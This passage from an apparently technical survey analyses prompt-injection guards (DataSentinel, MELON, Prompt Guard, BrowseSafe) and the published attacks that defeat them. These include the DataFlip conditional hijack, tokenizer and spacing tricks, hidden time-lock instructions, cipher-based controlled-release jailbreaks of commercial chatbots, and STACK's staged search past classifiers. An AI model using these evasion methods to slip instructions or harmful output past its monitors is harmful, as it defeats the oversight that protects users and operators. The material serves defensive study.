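DataSentinel is known-answer detection with a guard that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned to be *more* vulnerable to injection. They set up the training as a game against a simulated attacker:

$$\min_g\Big[\operatorname{mean}\max_{x_c}\big(-\ell(k,\,g(s_d(k)\|x_c)) - \alpha\,\ell(y_a,\,f(u,x_c))\big) + \beta\,\operatorname{mean}\,\ell(k,\,g(s_d(k)\|x))\Big].$$

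Here $x_c$ is a contaminated input and $x$ a clean one. The loss $\ell(k,\cdot)$ is small when the guard is likely to output the key, and $\ell(y_a,\cdot)$ is small when the target is likely to carry out the attacker's task. The inner maximization represents the attacker's search for an input that makes both losses small. The outer minimization changes the guard's weights so that it stops outputting the key on those inputs but still outputs it on clean ones. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, both 1 by default, balance these aims.

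Solving this exactly is impractical, so the training approximates the solution in three rounds. Each round runs ten steps of GCG, the token search described earlier, on a string that joins the clean text to the injected instruction, then fine-tunes the guard for 500 steps. All the training examples were news summarization tasks. The training took about three hours on one graphics card.

Liu and colleagues tested the guard on seven text tasks, including spam detection and sentiment analysis, using each as both the user's task and the attacker's. Across nine existing attacks and 35,700 contaminated inputs, the false positive rate was close to 0 and the false negative rate (the share of attacks the guard missed) was at most 0.07.

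Liu and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks, always with sentiment analysis as the attacker's task. The guard missed 87% of the optimized inputs when the user's task was also sentiment analysis, but at most 6% of the inputs in every other case. They explain that when the tasks match, the attacker needs no injected instruction, only data that the model misjudges.

The optimized attack ran for only 50 steps, so these low rates may partly reflect a small search. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) reports a white-box GCG attack that added a 20-token suffix to injected prompts. For injected spam detection, the attack raised evasion from 0% to 100%, but this rate doesn't measure whether the target also followed the injected prompts.

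### Two ways to miss an attack

Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* that the guard can output the key for two reasons. It may follow the detection instruction despite the injection, with probability $\varepsilon_1$, or it may follow an injected instruction that tells it to output the key, with probability $\varepsilon_2$.

An ordinary injection asks for something unrelated to the key, so only the first kind of failure lets it through and the false negative rate is $\varepsilon_1$. An adaptive attacker can write an instruction that leads the guard to output the key. The false negative rate then becomes

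$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2.$$

The attacker doesn't have to know the secret key for this, because the defender puts it in the guard's prompt, a few words before the attacker's text. The injected instruction only has to refer to the key.

Fine-tuning lowers $\varepsilon_1$ by making the guard more inclined to follow injected instructions, and that same inclination is $\varepsilon_2$. As an invented example, suppose an untuned guard follows the detection instruction in 20% of cases, the injected one in 60%, and neither in 20%, and that training changes these shares to 1%, 95% and 4%. The guard misses an ordinary injection when it follows the detection instruction, so its miss rate for these falls from 20% to 1%. It misses an adaptive injection when it follows either instruction, so its miss rate for those rises from 80% to 96%.

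Choudhary and colleagues tested the second kind of failure separately. They used injected text to ask DataSentinel's guard to output the key followed by a marker word. The detection instruction never mentions the marker word, so an output containing both is good evidence that the guard followed the attacker's instruction. The guard output both for 94.8% of 500 detection instructions with random keys.

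### DataFlip

Their full attack, DataFlip, adds the hijack. The input contains a condition about the prompt around it. If that prompt contains a detection instruction, the model should output the key, and otherwise it should carry out the attacker's task. The guard and the target read identical text, but the condition holds only in the guard's prompt. In symbols, a successful input $x$ satisfies

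$$g(s_d(k)\,\|\,x)=k \quad\text{and}\quad f(u,x)=y_a.$$

The attacker has to know the general form of the detection instruction, but needs no weights, gradients or optimization.

Choudhary and colleagues ran DataFlip against the DataSentinel guard with four targets, using 600 inputs for each of the attacker's tasks. They scored the target's answer against the correct answer to the attacker's task and gave zero to any input the guard caught. The table shows the results with Claude 4 Sonnet as the target.

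| Attacker's task | Detected by the guard | Attack score without the guard | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech detection | 1.3% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Grammar correction | 2.5% | 51.7% | 50.3% |
| Spam detection | 5.0% | 89.0% | 84.3% |
| Sentiment analysis | 6.3% | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| Duplicate sentence detection | 11.8% | 64.8% | 58.2% |
| Natural language inference | 12.7% | 85.3% | 74.2% |
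| Summarization | 53.5% | 35.8% | 14.4% |

The 88.8% for sentiment analysis was the highest joint success with any target. The guard reduced the attack score by at most about 11 percentage points, except for summarization. A target that attempts the attacker's task and gets it wrong also scores zero, so a low score doesn't always mean the target resisted. The attacker's tasks were harmless text exercises, so the scores don't measure how often the targets would have accepted a dangerous tool call.

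The lift of about 1.01 for sentiment analysis doesn't show that the two failures are independent, because lift could not have exceeded 1.07 with an evasion rate of 94%. Nearly every input defeated both models because the attacker had designed it to.

Summarization was probably the exception because of the training data. Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned the guard only on summarization, so it had learned to drop the key when the text contained a request for a summary. A DataFlip input with such a request gives the guard a familiar instruction to follow besides the condition. Choudhary and colleagues noted the overlap but did not test whether it caused the difference. The guard still missed nearly half of these inputs.

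Liu and colleagues included a hand-written conditional input among their adaptive attacks, and their guard detected it every time. With the same injected task, sentiment analysis, the guard missed 94% of the DataFlip inputs. DataFlip describes the detection instruction more closely and leaves out the benign text that usually surrounds an injection. Neither paper shows which of these changes caused the misses, but $\varepsilon_2$ clearly depends on the wording, so a guard that detects one conditional input may miss another that is worded differently.

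Choudhary and colleagues also tested the untuned model from which the guard was made. It missed 4.5% to 11.7% of DataFlip inputs, depending on the task, while the fine-tuned guard missed 46.5% to 98.7%. They conclude that fine-tuning did not improve robustness. However, the untuned model's low miss rates overstate its robustness, because it also flagged 79% to 100% of clean inputs. Fine-tuning reduced these false alarms enough to make the guard usable on ordinary text.

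Nasr and colleagues defeated DataSentinel differently, using attack text that a model learned to write through trial and error. They used sentiment analysis as the user's task and spam detection as the attacker's, then swapped the two. The guard missed the attack in every case, and the target reached over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task, about the same as with no defence. The example they print presents the attacker's task as the main job and the user's as a step towards it, and contains no condition about the surrounding prompt. So a defender who blocked every conditional instruction would still have been exposed.

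### Why the obvious repairs fall short

A defender could add DataFlip inputs to the guard's training data. WARD, another guard, is also trained on text aimed at it. But in known-answer detection, the guard has to follow injected instructions in general and ignore the ones that ask for the key. Choudhary and colleagues argue that these aims conflict, and that an attacker can reword the request in endless ways.

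Hiding the form of the detection instruction would make the attack harder, but the attacker could base the condition on the target's task instead, or on any other reliable difference between the two prompts. Choudhary and colleagues expect this to become easier as models get better at following instructions, though they did not test it. Another defense is to check every slice of the text separately, in the hope that one contains the bare malicious instruction. However, the number of slices grows quickly with the length of the text, and the attacker can choose wording that looks harmless in pieces. Choudhary and colleagues recommend having the guard classify the text instead of requiring it to follow the injected instruction. That removes this particular flaw, although the guard is still a language model reading the attacker's text.

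When one model serves as both guard and target, an input that passes the guard has failed to hijack the model in that role, but it can still hijack the model as the target. Liu and colleagues tested this with two models, StruQ and SecAlign, whose developers had trained them to ignore instructions in data. The user's task was hate detection and the attacker's was sentiment analysis. After optimization, the guard missed 99% of the inputs with StruQ and 95% with SecAlign. Of the missed inputs, 5% with StruQ and 4% with SecAlign made the same model carry out the attacker's task when it acted as the target.

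Joint success was therefore low, at about 5% and 4% of all inputs, but the guard did almost nothing to lower it. The attacks also reduced accuracy on the user's task, hate detection, from 0.65 to 0.45 with StruQ and from 0.70 to 0.50 with SecAlign. Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining hijacks to the rest of the prompt, which affects whether a model follows an injected instruction. The same model can therefore ignore the instruction in the test but follow it during the user's task.

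### MELON

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, apply a similar idea to agents that use tools. They reason that a hijacked agent's next action depends mainly on the attacker's text and hardly at all on the user's request. If the request disappeared, the agent would still take the same action. MELON tests this by running the target a second time without the request:

1. The agent proposes its next tool calls, but the application does not execute them yet.
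2. The same model receives a second, masked prompt. It contains the results of earlier tool calls as a single file, with a neutral request to summarize the file and follow any instructions in it.
3. MELON adds any tool calls from the masked run to a list that it keeps for the whole task.
4. It compares each proposed call with every call on the list, and stops the agent if two are similar enough.

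MELON tries to detect whether an injection has actually hijacked the agent. In the earlier example, the agent summarizes an inbox containing an email that asks for a message to an outside address. If the agent proposes that message in both the normal and the masked run, MELON stops it. If the agent proposes it only in the masked run, the injection has failed to divert the real agent, and the work continues.

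The list is necessary because the real agent may finish the user's task before starting the attacker's, while the masked run starts the attacker's task immediately. The comparison excludes the model's prose and, for emails, covers only the recipients. When Zhu and colleagues compared complete responses instead, attack success in one test rose from 0.95% to 17.33%.

MELON reduced average attack success on AgentDojo from 16.06% to 0.24% with GPT-4o and from 28.50% to 1.27% with Llama 3.3 70B. AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated agent tasks with 629 attack cases, and the tests used four hand-written styles of injection. MELON also roughly doubled the number of model calls, and GPT-4o's task completion rate when there was no attack fell from 80% to 68%.

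The false positive rate with GPT-4o was 9.28%. All of the false positives came from tasks in which the user had asked the agent to act on outside text, for example by paying a bill or working through a to-do list. Zhu and colleagues regard such requests as real security risks, but a user who wants a bill paid would still find the agent blocked.

MELON detects attacks by comparing tool calls, so it can miss attacks that need none, even when the attacker doesn't adapt to it. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. In 73% of them, the attacker had a goal that needed no tool call, for example getting the agent to persuade the user to make an expensive purchase.

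The paper's full title calls the defence provable. The proof concerns a version that runs $n$ different masked prompts and averages their similarity scores. If the expected score under attack is $\mu$ and the alarm threshold is $\theta$, the probability of missing an attack is at most

$$e^{-2n(\mu-\theta)^2},$$

provided that $\mu > \theta$. With $\mu=0.7$, $\theta=0.5$ and 100 masked prompts, the bound is $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03%. An adaptive attacker would try to break the condition. If the text makes the masked runs behave differently from the real one, $\mu$ can fall below $\theta$, and the bound then guarantees nothing however many prompts the defender adds. The version that Zhu and colleagues tested on AgentDojo used a single masked prompt.

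Nasr and colleagues broke that condition in practice. Their automated search reached a 76% attack success rate with Llama 3.3 70B as the target, without being told how MELON works. By chance, it found inputs that triggered the malicious calls only when the user's real request was present. Given full knowledge of the defence, the search soon found a conditional strategy, in which the text tells a model that is summarizing a file to disregard the malicious instruction, and the success rate rose to 95%. Human participants produced another 69 successful injections.

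Nasr and colleagues say MELON implicitly relies on the attacker not knowing the masked prompt. The 76% figure suggests secrecy gives limited protection against an attacker who can try many inputs and see which ones work. *MetaPI* (2026), which turns ordinary agent benchmarks into injection benchmarks, still implements MELON with a fixed instruction in the masked run, so the attacker has a stable cue to look for.

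### When the attacker can recognize the test

In both defences, the test prompt has to differ from the real one. Known-answer detection adds an instruction with a known answer, and MELON removes the user's request. The defender needs this difference to detect attacks, but an attacker can write instructions that depend on it. The attack on MELON without prior knowledge shows that the attacker doesn't need to understand the difference, as long as a search can find text that makes the model respond differently to the two prompts.

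A defender can avoid the separate test by placing the check inside the target's real run. *AgentShield* (2026) does this with traps such as fake tools, which a hijacked agent may try to use. It tested the traps against 48 attacks written to evade them, some by an attacker who knew the fake tools' names or the entire defence. The traps caught all 43 attacks that hijacked the GPT-4o-mini agent, while GPT-5-mini refused every attack. On open models, the traps missed 5 of the 17 successful attacks on Llama 3.3 and 2 of the 24 on DeepSeek-V3.

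These numbers are small, and an automated search might do better than 48 prepared attacks. But knowing about a trap in the real run helps an attacker less than knowing about a separate test, because the attacker has to make the agent carry out the malicious task and avoid the trap in the same run. With a separate test, the attacker only needs text that makes the model respond differently depending on which prompt contains it, so a good test result is weak evidence of what the target will do with the same text.

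## Text that the guard and the target process differently

DataFlip gives both models identical text and relies on the different prompts around it. In many applications the text differs too. Before a model processes a web page, software converts the page to another format, cleans up the characters, truncates the text and splits it into tokens. If the application does this differently for the guard and the target, the two models receive different inputs from the same page.

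Write $v_G(x)$ for what the guard receives when the attacker submits $x$, and $v_T(x)$ for what the target receives. The conditions for joint success become

$$s(v_G(x)) < \tau \quad\text{and}\quad f(u, v_T(x)) = y_a.$$

The attacker looks for a document that is harmless or meaningless in the guard's version and still an instruction in the target's version.

These attacks exploit differences between the guard and the target, unlike transfer, which exploits their similarities. An operator can make transfer less likely by choosing a guard with a different tokenizer and different training, but each of those differences may let an attacker write a document that only the target can read. A guard built from the target's own model removes many of these differences but shares more of the target's weaknesses.

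### Characters and spaces

Unicode contains many characters that look alike, such as the Latin and the Cyrillic "a", and some that are invisible. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), on attacks against automated fact-checkers, describes how characters outside a small classifier's vocabulary turn into an "unknown" token or the wrong word fragments, so the classifier often loses the words that matter most. A larger target model may still recover them from context.

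The usual fix is to normalize text before classifying it. NFKC, a standard procedure, replaces variants such as full-width letters with their ordinary forms. It does not change Cyrillic letters or zero-width spaces, so a defender also needs a table of look-alikes and a rule for invisible characters.

In the best-known failure of this kind, ordinary spaces defeated Prompt-Guard-86M, the first version of Meta's PromptGuard. The security company Robust Intelligence tested the guard in July 2024, and its *Bypassing Meta's LLaMA Classifier* (2024) describes a simple exploit in which the attacker removes the punctuation and puts spaces between the letters. According to ChannelE2E's *Study shows Meta AI safety system easily compromised*, this cut detection from 100% to 0.2%. That figure measures only evasion of the guard, not whether the attack worked on the model behind it. The researchers compared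 the guard with mDeBERTa, the Microsoft model that Meta had fine-tuned to make it. Fine-tuning had barely changed how the model represented single letters, so the guard had apparently learned to recognise suspicious words but not the same words with spaces between their letters.

*All You Need is "Love"* (2018), a study of hate-speech filters, had already proposed a possible fix, which was to delete every space before classification. It proposed this only for models that read character by character, because models that read whole words need the spaces to tell words apart.

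In *Tokenization Confusion*, Chester (2025) inspected the configuration of Prompt Guard 2, which Meta released in 2025. He found that the guard applies NFKC Unicode normalization, removes all spaces, and leaves the tokenizer to infer where the words were. This rejoins spaced-out letters before the guard classifies them, but it also removes real word boundaries that the target still receives.

### Tokens

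Prompt Guard 2 uses a Unigram tokenizer, which stores a log-probability for every token in its vocabulary. Among all the ways to cut a string into tokens $t_1,\dots,t_m$, it chooses the one with the highest total,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(t_i).$$

Suppose the log-probability is −10 for "nowhere", −7 each for "now" and "here", −6 for "no" and −8 for "where" (invented numbers). Without spaces, "now here" and "no where" are the same string. That string scores −10 as one token and −14 as either pair, so the guard processes both phrases as "nowhere". Most open targets use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which typically splits text at the spaces first and then merges frequent pairs of letters within each piece. Such a target keeps "now" and "here" separate.

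Chester looked for innocent words whose letters would join with those of a suspicious word next to them. A script tried every entry in the guard's vocabulary in front of the suspicious word and kept those that broke it up. A separate tool showed which tokens raised the score for "malicious". One rewritten injection scored 82% "benign" and another 99%. When Chester gave the first to Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, the model's reasoning treated the text as an instruction to follow. Chester demonstrated this on a few prompts, gave no overall success rate, and says he has no formula that works on every target.

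In TokenBreak, an attack by the security company HiddenLayer, the attacker adds letters to chosen words so that the guard's tokenizer splits them in unfamiliar places, while the target can still understand the misspelled words. HiddenLayer found that the attack worked on classifiers with BPE or WordPiece tokenizers but not on those with Unigram tokenizers, and it advises defenders to choose Unigram. The researchers also suggest training on examples of the trick and checking how the tokenizer splits the input (The Hacker News, 2025).

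Chester's guard was a Unigram model, so HiddenLayer's advice to use one stops the added letters but not the fused words. A Unigram guard that kept the spaces in its input might resist both, but it would again have to handle words with spaces between their letters.

Larger guards have a related weakness. *Emoji Attack* (2024) reports that inserting a character to split words could mislead Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldLM, which are language models trained to judge text. The most direct fix is to use a guard that shares the target's tokenizer, though this also makes the combined gradient attacks described earlier easier.

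### Length

Prompt Guard 2 processes at most 512 tokens at a time, as Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) note in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*. That is roughly 400 English words. If the application gives the guard only the first 512 tokens of a longer text, an attacker can put the injection after that point, where only the target will process it.

The standard repair is to slide a window along the whole document. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, built a guard for AI agents that browse the web. It scores overlapping windows of 512 tokens and gives the page the highest score of any window:

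$$s(x) = \max_w f(w).$$

The injection's position then has little effect on the score. If each window overlaps half of the previous one, any passage of up to 256 tokens appears whole in at least one window. An attacker can still split an instruction across distant paragraphs that only the target processes together.

Long pages also give the guard more chances to raise a false alarm. A page of 10,000 tokens needs about 40 half-overlapping windows. If each window had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one on the page would be $1-0.999^{40}$, or about 3.9%. To compensate, the operator has to raise the threshold for flagging each window, which makes each window easier to evade.

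Some inputs are too long even for guards with much larger windows. Jev 1.13, one of the classifiers that Chen and colleagues tested, returned a result for only 88% of the HTML pages because the rest exceeded its length limit. An operator must block such pages, truncate them, or let them through unchecked.

### Text that takes work to read

With encoded text, unlike in the cases above, the guard may receive every character and still not recover the message. The guard usually runs with less computation than the target, so an attacker can write text that takes more computation to decode than the guard is allowed to use, but no more than the target will use. This difference is known in the literature as resource asymmetry.

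*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea as a theorem. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist an attacker and a language model such that the attacker's prompts make the model produce harmful output, and no guard that runs significantly faster than the model can tell those prompts from the innocent ones.

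The proof hides a message in the random choices that a text generator makes:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction. The key is the solution to a puzzle that takes a set amount of time to solve. The puzzle and the encrypted text together look like random bits.
2. The attacker runs the generator of innocent prompts but uses these bits wherever it would normally draw random ones. If "Kind regards" and "Best regards" are equally likely, the next bit decides between them.
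3. The finished prompt looks like any other from the generator, because the bits behind it look random.
4. The target works backwards from the wording to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and carries it out.

The puzzle is to compute

$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n,$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret primes. Without the primes, the known method is to square $r$ again and again, $t$ times, and extra computers don't help because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The attacker chose the primes and can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent modulo $\phi(n)$, which is the product of each prime minus one.

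With $n = 7 \times 11 = 77$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, a solver needs ten squarings to reach 16. The attacker computes $\phi(n) = 6 \times 10 = 60$, reduces $2^{10} = 1024$ to 4 modulo 60, and gets the same answer from $2^4$. In a real puzzle, $n$ has hundreds of digits, and the attacker sets $t$ so that the target can finish but the guard cannot.

The theorem assumes that such puzzles cannot be solved faster, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also concerns a target model into which Ball and colleagues deliberately build step 4, and they concede that this model may be contrived. The guard in the theorem cannot access the target's weights when it screens prompts. The result therefore rules out an external guard that works for *every* possible model while using less computation than the target. It doesn't show that a guard with less computation must fail for the models people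 use, and it doesn't apply to a guard that uses as much computation as the target.

Two variants cover guards with any practical amount of computing time. One assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, and the other assumes public-key encryption. Both need a model that cooperates with the attacker, through a shared secret or a published key. Another variant covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. If a hidden watermark can survive a certain class of edits, a hidden instruction can survive them too.

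### Controlled-release prompting

Fairoze and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) tested whether ordinary models are vulnerable to a similar attack. Their jailbreaks replace the puzzle with a letter-substitution cipher, which the target can decode one character at a time. They say their method has no formal connection to the proof, because nothing guarantees that a cipher is slow to break.

The attacker sends two messages. The first contains a known jailbreak and a harmful request, both encoded, and an instruction to decode them. In the second, the attacker asks the target to respond to the decoded text. By then that text is part of the target's earlier output, which an input guard usually doesn't check. A longer variant replaces each letter with a phrase describing it, which can make the prompt too long for the guard's context window.

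Fairoze and colleagues tried twelve harmful requests on the web chat products of four companies, using model versions from 2025. They compared the cipher attack with the plain request, the unencoded jailbreak, and an older kind of attack that uses the same cipher but makes the target encode its answer.

| Model | Plain request | Jailbreak, not encoded | Answer in code | Controlled release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
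| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 67% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Grok 3 | 17% | 92% | 0% | 100% |
| Magistral (Mistral) | 50% | 92% | 0% | 92% |

Only the Gemini and DeepSeek results show that decoding in two steps made a large difference. On Grok and Magistral, the unencoded jailbreak already worked on 11 of 12 requests, though for Grok this includes partial successes in which harmful content appeared in the visible reasoning. The companies do not publish how they combine their safeguards, so it is unclear whether a guard or the target's own training stopped the plain requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI resisted the attack. They often began writing the harmful answer, then removed it, which suggests a filter on the output.

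Fairoze and colleagues tested 14 open guards directly on 4,000 prompts of each attack type. The table gives the average score for seven of them and the threshold that best separated benign from malicious prompts on an ordinary benchmark. The average does not show what share of prompts a guard would block. "Thinking" means the model writes out reasoning before it answers.

| Guard | Time per prompt | Threshold | Jailbreak, not encoded | Cipher | Letters described |
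|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 52 ms | 0.9999 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 277 ms | 0.9982 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| PIGuard | 6 ms | 0.4966 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B, thinking | 579 ms | 0.8106 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 1,463 ms | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47 ms | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1, thinking | 3,486 ms | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

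Fairoze and colleagues describe the low scores of Prompt Guard 2 as a severe regression from the first version. But the first version's threshold was 0.9999, so it probably also gave very high scores to many benign prompts. If so, its score of 0.99 on encoded text is not evidence that it recognised an attack.

The best evidence for resource asymmetry comes from DeepSeek's V3 and R1. R1 is based on V3 and has the same number of parameters, but it reasons at length before answering. On the cipher, R1 scored 0.95 on average and V3 scored 0.05. R1 averaged about 2,400 tokens per prompt, and wrote tens of thousands for each encoded one. YuFeng-XGuard could also reason but still scored 0.00, so some guards were limited by skill as much as by time.

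A defender could decode a simple cipher with a few lines of code. Fairoze and colleagues argue, however, that the attacker can always invent another encoding, and that blocking all encoded text would also block legitimate questions from programmers and students. They recommend checking the output as well, since the target has to write the decoded instructions before it can act on them.

Encoded text is harder to use in a prompt injection than in a jailbreak, where the user asks the target to decode it. An attacker who plants the text in a web page has to include a readable request to decode it, which the guard can detect and the target may ignore. The attacker also can't send a second message at the right moment. Fairoze and colleagues say that one message can hold both steps, but that models occasionally ignore the second. An operator would probably inconvenience fewer people by blocking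 undecodable passages in retrieved pages than by blocking them in a chat.

Encoded injections seem to be rare so far. Chen and colleagues collected 38,675 pages with injections, most of them from websites that a deployed browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026, and labelled 17 as using encoding. But their procedure could easily miss encoded text, because they found candidate pages with a classifier and a list of suspicious phrases, then had three language models confirm each injection.

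### Language

A guard trained mostly on English may give an arbitrary score to an injection in another language, even though the target interprets it correctly. Chen and colleagues found that 24.4% of the injections in their collection shared no language with the surrounding page, most often because the injection was in English and the page was not. About 89% of the injections contained English, compared with 78% of the pages, although the search for candidate pages may have favoured English ones. A guard that handles only English would therefore recognise the language of most injections found in the wild, but an attacker who knows of this limitation can write the injection in another language.

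Defenders can fine-tune a multilingual base model, which requires examples of attacks and harmless text in each language. They can also translate everything into English first, but this adds a model call for every document, and a language model asked to translate an injection may follow it instead.

### HTML, extracted text, accessibility tree and screenshot

A browser agent can receive a web page as HTML source, as text extracted into Markdown (a simple format with headings and links), as an accessibility tree (the outline that browsers provide to screen readers), or as a screenshot. Converting the page can remove an injection, since extracted text usually leaves out HTML comments, and text inside a picture may appear only in the screenshot. A guard that checks the Markdown can therefore miss an instruction in a comment that the agent reads in the HTML.

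BrowseSafe++ tests a milder problem, in which the injection is present in every format the detectors see. Chen and colleagues rendered each page in all four views and kept it only if the injection appeared in each one. They paired each page with a clean copy so that a detector couldn't succeed by recognising the topic. Differences between the columns below therefore come from how the detectors handle the formats, not from missing text. Each cell gives the F1 score on the test pages, with the false positive rate in brackets.

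| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 0.98 (1.4%) | 0.93 (7.4%) | 0.93 (5.8%) | 0.93 (6.1%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.92 (14.3%) | 0.91 (15.1%) | 0.92 (13.8%) | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.89 (21.0%) | 0.89 (21.2%) | 0.90 (19.1%) | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.89 (22.7%) | 0.90 (19.2%) | 0.91 (17.5%) | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.80 (45.9%) | 0.80 (33.3%) | 0.83 (26.4%) | 0.79 (28.1%) |
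| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.78 (48.4%) | 0.72 (28.8%) | 0.78 (39.5%) | 0.38 (6.7%) |

The authors built BrowseSafe-Guard, a pair of small detectors with 0.8 billion parameters each, one for text and one for screenshots. They trained both on pages from the same collection. This gives the detectors an advantage over the general models, which worked from a written policy.

The strongest general models changed little between the text views, though GPT-5.5 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on HTML and trailed it on the other two. The kind of attack mattered more. In Markdown, the share of attacks caught fell by about 14 to 16 percentage points for injections that assign the agent a new role, advertise a tool or override its preferences, but by only 4 points for those that tell it to ignore earlier instructions. An evaluation on one view can therefore miss a weakness in another. For example, GPT-5.4 nano would look like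 a mediocre detector on HTML but a nearly useless one on screenshots.

Checking several views catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, detected 73.7% of attacks in its best single view and 87.7% when a flag in any of the three text views counted. It also flagged 35% of the clean accessibility trees, so the combined false positive rate cannot have been much lower than that.

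### What the repairs cost

Canonicalizing the input means converting it to one standard form before either model processes it. The target must receive that form too, because a guard that cleans only its own copy creates a new mismatch, as Prompt Guard 2 did with spaces. But cleaning can remove information the target needs. NFKC turns "x²" into "x2". Deleting invisible characters damages Persian spelling and splits some emoji into several. Deleting spaces would ruin code. An operator can canonicalize characters and invisible marks for both models with moderate drawbacks, but can't extend this to every encoding.

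Giving the guard and the target the same bytes takes less work. The application converts the page once, sends the resulting text to the guard, and passes exactly that text to the target if the guard approves it. This removes mismatches between views of the page, and also removes mismatches from truncation if the guard processes the whole text. The two models may still split the text into different tokens, and the target may decode something that the guard can't.

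Chen and colleagues tested this kind of setup against an adaptive attacker. BrowseSafe-Guard checked each page in Markdown before an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite read it. The attacker had 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks, and a language model revised the injection after every failure. The guard blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections. After 64 attempts, the attacks had succeeded on 84% of the tasks, compared with 94% without the guard, and nearly all the successes came from pages the guard had passed. The guard slowed the attacker down. After eight attempts, the success rate was 60% with the guard and 79% without it. The guard also reduced the agent's success on tasks with no attack from 98% to 91%.

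The remaining option is a larger guard, which needs less special training and can decode more encoded text but is more expensive. Chen and colleagues put the cost of BrowseSafe-Guard at about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for frontier models, which also raised more false alarms in most cases.

An operator can use the target model as its own guard, so that the tokenizer, languages and decoding ability all match. Chen and colleagues had fifteen models classify pages and, in a separate run, carry out tasks on the same pages. In 74% of the 11,035 cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection as an attack when classifying the page. Using the same model as a guard would thus have stopped most of the injections that hijacked it. In the other 26%, the model missed the injection when classifying the page and followed it when carrying out the task, so these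 failures were not caused by differences between guard and target.

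## Using the guard's verdicts to search for a working input

The attacker in Chen and colleagues' browser test had no access to the guard's weights. A language model simply revised the injection after every failure, and 64 attempts were enough on most tasks. Such a search repeats four steps:

1. Propose a change to the current text.
2. Submit the new version to the guarded application.
3. Observe the response.
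4. Keep the change if the result is better, discard it if not, and start again.

Gradient search follows the same loop, but the attacker uses the models' weights to score each candidate. Without the weights, the attacker has to judge progress from the application's responses, so the speed of the search depends on what those responses contain.

### Scores, labels and unexplained failures

Suppose a guard blocks any text that scores 0.50 or more, and an attacker tries three edits to a blocked injection. The numbers are invented.

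| Candidate | Guard's score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | Blocked |
| Edit A | 0.98 | Blocked |
| Edit B | 0.88 | Blocked |
| Edit C | 0.96 | Blocked |

An attacker who sees the scores keeps edit B and builds on it. Six improvements of that size would bring the score below the threshold. Nasr and colleagues' search, which had access to scores, used this kind of signal. An attacker who sees only the labels gets four identical results and has no reason to prefer B to A.

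A label is most useful when the attacker can't predict it. If a share $p$ of the candidates pass, each label carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. That is one full bit when half the candidates pass, but only about 0.011 bits when one in a thousand does. In the table, where every candidate is far above the threshold, the labels carry almost nothing.

Attackers gain much more if they can also see which component rejected the input. Suppose an attack has one part for the guard and another for the target, the parts don't interfere, and one candidate in 100 works for each part. If every failure looks the same, the attacker can only test complete pairs, and one pair in 10,000 works. If the response shows whether the guard or the target refused, the attacker can vary the guard's part until the guard stops blocking, which takes about 100 attempts. The attacker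 then keeps that part and spends about another 100 attempts on the target's part, for a total of about 200 instead of 10,000.

A stranger who plants an injection usually sees only an unexplained failure, as noted earlier, and learns even less.

### STACK and the component that blocked the query

McKenzie and colleagues arrange attackers on a grid by opacity, which runs from black-box to white-box access, and separability, which has three levels.

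| Separability | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Separable | Run each component alone and see its output |
| Semi-separable | Submit queries only to the whole pipeline, but find out which component blocked them |
| Inseparable | Submit queries to the whole pipeline and see only the overall result |

Their main attack assumes that the attacker has semi-separable access and sees only decisions. The pipeline placed the target, Qwen3-14B, between an input classifier and an output classifier, both made by prompting Gemma 2. The jailbreak works from front to back because a block by the input classifier hides what the later components would have done. It first rewords the request to persuade the target, then looks for text that gets a wide range of requests past the input classifier, and finally works on the output classifier.

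On ClearHarm, a set of plainly dangerous requests about weapons, the best ordinary attack never succeeded against this pipeline. STACK succeeded on 71% of the requests, despite the strict 15% refusal setting. This was the best result from four finished attacks. Against the target with no classifiers, STACK did worse than the ordinary attack, because the text added for the classifiers distracted the target. STACK did better against the full pipeline only because the ordinary attack never got through the classifiers.

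McKenzie and colleagues also tested an attacker with inseparable access, who prepares the attack on a self-built pipeline with different classifiers and then transfers it to the real one. The attack succeeded on 33% of the requests. To save time, the researchers chose the best candidates by checking them against the real pipeline's individual components, which gave the attacker some help.

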